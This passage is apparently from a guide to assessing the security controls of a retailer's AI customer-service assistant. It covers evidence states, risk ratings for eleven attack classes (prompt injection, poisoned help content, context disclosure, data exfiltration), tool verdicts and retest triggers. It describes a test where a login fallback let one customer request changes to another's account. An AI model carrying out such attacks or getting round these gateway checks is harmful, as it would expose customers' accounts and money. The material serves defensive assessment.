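| The latest retest | The certificate reflects only the annual audit |

The version of the standard matters a good deal to anyone worried about another Drift. The July 2026 release includes a requirement on leaked credentials, A008, and suggests that suppliers keep customers' OAuth tokens in a dedicated, encrypted store. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, which reproduces the January 2026 version, has no such requirement. A supplier certified under the January version may store tokens securely, but the certificate isn't evidence that it does.

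The retest report should list attempts and successes for each kind of attack. ElevenLabs says its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, an average of about 417 per category. Even if the tests in a category were all independent and no attack succeeded, the true attack success rate for that category could be as high as 0.7%.

The retailer should follow up on any exceptions in a supplier's audit report. Suppose the chat supplier's SOC 2 report shows that 3 of 25 sampled former employees kept their access for more than a week. The retailer should ask whether any of the three could read customers' tokens. If the supplier can't say, the retailer should assume they could and rely on its own address restriction.

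Even a perfect report covers only the supplier's product, not how the retailer uses it. Limebear says companies building on ElevenLabs' platform start with up to 75% of the AIUC-1 requirements met. The rest depend on each company's own setup, which for the example assistant includes the refund limits and the check on who owns an order.

### Judging each row

The assessor now returns to the control matrix and assigns each row one of five states. The decision depends on that state and on whether the retailer could reverse or cap the harm.

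| Evidence | If the retailer can reverse or cap the harm | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| No control | Add a cap, or have a named manager accept the risk in writing | Withhold the tool |
| Control untested | Release with a low cap and test within two weeks | Withhold until someone tests it |
| Test failed | Lower the cap until a fix passes | Withhold until a fix passes |
| Design shown, operation not | Release and collect the records | Release for a fixed period with daily checks |
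| Both shown | Release | Release, with a named manager accepting what remains |

An untested control is no better than one that failed its test. After a failure, the engineers at least know what to fix, but a blank result can look better in a report because it seems neutral.

The row gets the state of its weakest claim. If a control works in web chat but fails by email, the assessor records a failure and notes where it happened.

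### Rating the remaining risk

To rate the remaining risk, the assessor asks how bad the harm would be, how exposed the retailer is to it, and how strong the evidence is that the control will hold. AIUC suggests measures of exposure, including the value and speed of the payments an agent can make, the records it can read, the outsiders it can contact, and the time it takes to detect and reverse a mistake.

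Missing evidence should never lower a risk rating. The assessor treats an untested or failed control as absent, and a control with only design evidence as one that could stop working unnoticed.

By early December, the retailer has replaced the shared service account with a separate credential for each tool, and the help search returns only text that an editor has approved. The ratings might then look like this:

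| Attack class | Evidence | Worst harm still possible | Who could cause it | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acting on someone else's account | Test failed | A lost account | Any signed-in customer, during a login outage | High |
| 2. Refunds outside policy | Design shown, operation not | Small refunds that bypass the gateway, with no daily limit | Anyone who finds the route | High |
| 3. Hidden instructions | Both shown | A misleading reply | Anyone whose text reaches a case | Medium |
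| 4. Reading another customer's data | Both shown | One customer's orders, through a stolen password | A thief with the password | Low |
| 5. Poisoned help content | Design shown, operation not | False answers to many customers | Anyone who posts a question that an editor approves | Medium |
| 6. Sending data or deceptive messages out | Both shown | Deceptive wording without a link | Anyone who can get text to the model | Low |
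| 7. Disclosure of hidden context | Both shown | Attackers learn the $50 threshold | Anyone | Low |
| 8. Unsafe output in a browser | Both shown | Code runs in a new window that nobody has tested | Anyone, if the retailer adds one | Low |
| 9. Exhausting budget or capacity | Both shown | Customers lose the assistant for a day | Anyone, without an account | Medium |
| 10. Supplier or credential compromise | Design shown, operation not | A leak of every stored conversation | Anyone who breaks into a supplier | High |
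| 11. Winning a staff approval | Both shown | A large refund on a false claim | Any real customer | Medium |

The second row is high because of the nine November refunds in the payment ledger that had no matching gateway record. If they bypassed the gateway, they also bypassed its limit of 100 a day. The limit passed its test, but the retailer can't show that it applied to every refund.

A manager may want a single figure for all of this, but a total can hide a serious weakness. Suppose each row gets two points if the assessor has both kinds of evidence, one for evidence of design alone and none otherwise. The assistant scores 17 out of 22, or 77%, but an attacker who wants an account will use the weakness in the first row, and full marks in seven other rows won't prevent that. The total is also a poor guide to what to fix next, because keeping the editors' approval records for a month would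 add one point, the same as fixing the address change.

Averaging also treats the rows as unrelated. A stolen credential could explain the nine refunds, so the gaps in rows 2 and 10 may be a single problem. The report should omit the average, as well as the percentage of filled cells.

### A verdict for each tool

The retailer has to decide which tools customers may use, so the assessor turns the ratings into a recommendation for each tool. Because the assistant is already live, withholding a tool means switching it off.

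| Tool | Verdict on 4 December 2026 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Search help articles | Released | The search returned the tester's invented word only after an editor had approved it |
| Read an order | Released | The order database returns only the signed-in customer's orders, and November's records match |
| Pay a refund | Released with a lower cap | The retailer can't explain nine refunds |
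| Change an email address | Withheld | The identity test failed |
| Email a transcript | Released | Every transcript in November's mail log went to the account's own address |
| Hand over to staff | Released | It moves no money, and large refunds still need approval |

**Order lookup.** The tester stopped the login system and requested customer B's order from customer A's session. Without a login, the session had no token for the order database, so the database returned nothing. The refund tool issued no refund either, because the gateway uses the same token to look up the price.

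**Refunds.** The new cap has to be in the payment software, since a cap in the gateway wouldn't affect refunds that never pass through it. If automatic refunds averaged $22 in November, 70 a day would have cost about $1,540 a day. A cap of $2,000 a day leaves some room for busy days and reduces the most an attacker could collect in 30 days to $60,000, from $150,000 under the gateway's limits. Refunds beyond the cap go to staff. The cap stays until someone has explained the nine refunds and the ledger has matched the gateway log for a full month.

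**Email changes.** The gateway correctly got the account from the login system, but an engineer had written a fallback that used the account number in the tool call when the login system didn't respond. The tester, signed in as customer A, could then request a change to customer B's email address. The account system still sent a confirmation link to B, so the address didn't change.

The link is now the only control left, and it depends on B reading an email carefully, so the fact that it worked is a weak reason to keep the tool on. An attacker could send thousands of customers a genuine message from the retailer and wait for some of them to click. Switching the tool off would add little work for staff. If the assistant handles 31 address changes a week, or about 130 a month, staff could make them all in about 22 hours a month at ten minutes each, and many customers can make the change on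 their own account page.

Supplier risk isn't specific to any one tool. The address restriction has passed its test but has only been running since 1 December, so under the rule above the chat supplier's token may stay in use for a fixed period with daily checks. The head of security accepts this risk in a written statement that expires on 15 January, and reviews the token's use every morning.

A named manager at the retailer makes all these decisions. The assessor recommends, and a supplier with a certificate doesn't get a vote.

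### A sample finding

Each problem becomes a finding that somebody can act on without having read the rest of the assessment.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | With the login system stopped, the gateway accepted customer A's request to change customer B's email address |
| Claim refuted | The gateway rejects any address change unless that account is signed in to the web chat |
| Evidence | Test of 2 December 2026, with the gateway record and the confirmation email to B |
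| Possible harm | B loses the account if she follows the link |
| Owner | Gateway lead |
| Until then | The tool is off in every channel |
| Deadline | 18 December 2026 |
| Retest | Someone other than the owner repeats every identity test in all three channels, with the login system running, slow and stopped |
| Closes when | The gateway refuses every call for B's account, and A can still request a change to her own |

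If the gateway lead misses the deadline, the tool stays off. The retailer should avoid restrictions that end on a set date even if nobody has fixed the fault.

After the tool returns, the hourly test call that requests another customer's account should include a short simulated login failure in the test copy. Without it, the call would not reach the fallback code until the live login system had an outage, which may not happen for months.

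### When to assess again

A verdict applies to the versions and limits listed in it. When one of these changes, the assessor reopens the affected rows and repeats their tests. AIUC also prefers this to a full reassessment, provided the company can show that the rest of the system is unaffected.

| Change | Rows to reopen | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 11 | Fixed attacks, new attacks by skilled testers, ordinary service cases |
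| System prompt | 2, 3, 7 | Fixed attacks, requests with and without the changed instruction, a search of the context for secrets |
| New tool | 1, 3, 4, 6, 9, 10, and perhaps a new row | The five permission questions, direct gateway calls, combinations with the existing tools |
| New content source | 3, 4, 5, 7 | Harmless planted text, plus searches for an invented word without approval or access rights |
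| Changed limit | 2, 9 or 11 | Calls just below and just above the limit, and two at once. If more refunds go to staff, planted requests as well |
| New channel | 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 | Every identity test, attacks through that channel, harmless code in the window that displays it |
| New supplier | 10, and every row that relies on the supplier | Token use from an outside address, revocation, deletion, and a fresh review of its reports |

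A new model doesn't require retesting enforced controls such as the gateway's ownership check, which saves work because the retailer may change models several times a year. A change of model supplier requires the tests in both the first and last lines.

Some changes happen without any decision by the retailer. If the model's name in the supplier's responses changes, the monitoring system should alert the assessor. A supplier's own suppliers can change too. Between February and May 2026, Salesloft added three companies that process its customers' data, two of them for chat. In March it announced that it would phase out Drift and refer customers to one of those two, 1mind (Demand Gen Report, *Clari + Salesloft, 1mind Partner to Advance Revenue Orchestration*, 2026). A company that accepted the referral would have a new chat supplier and new tokens to test.

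The retailer should also reopen rows after an incident, even if nothing in the system has changed. If it learns of a breach at the email service, it should check that supplier's token the same day. If an attack on another retailer's assistant succeeds, it should add that attack as a new fixed case. Because some changes go unnoticed, it should repeat the tests for its worst consequences every three months, even without a known change or incident.

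Companies often set a threshold so that trivial changes don't require new testing. AIUC-1 gives the example of requiring approval when a change moves test performance by 10% or more. A performance threshold is risky as the only trigger, because a new model may answer ordinary questions just as well and still be easier to attack. Three updates that each lower a score by 9% would also all stay under the threshold, but together they lower it by about 25%. The retailer should therefore compare each new version with the last one it assessed, even if there have been several others in between.
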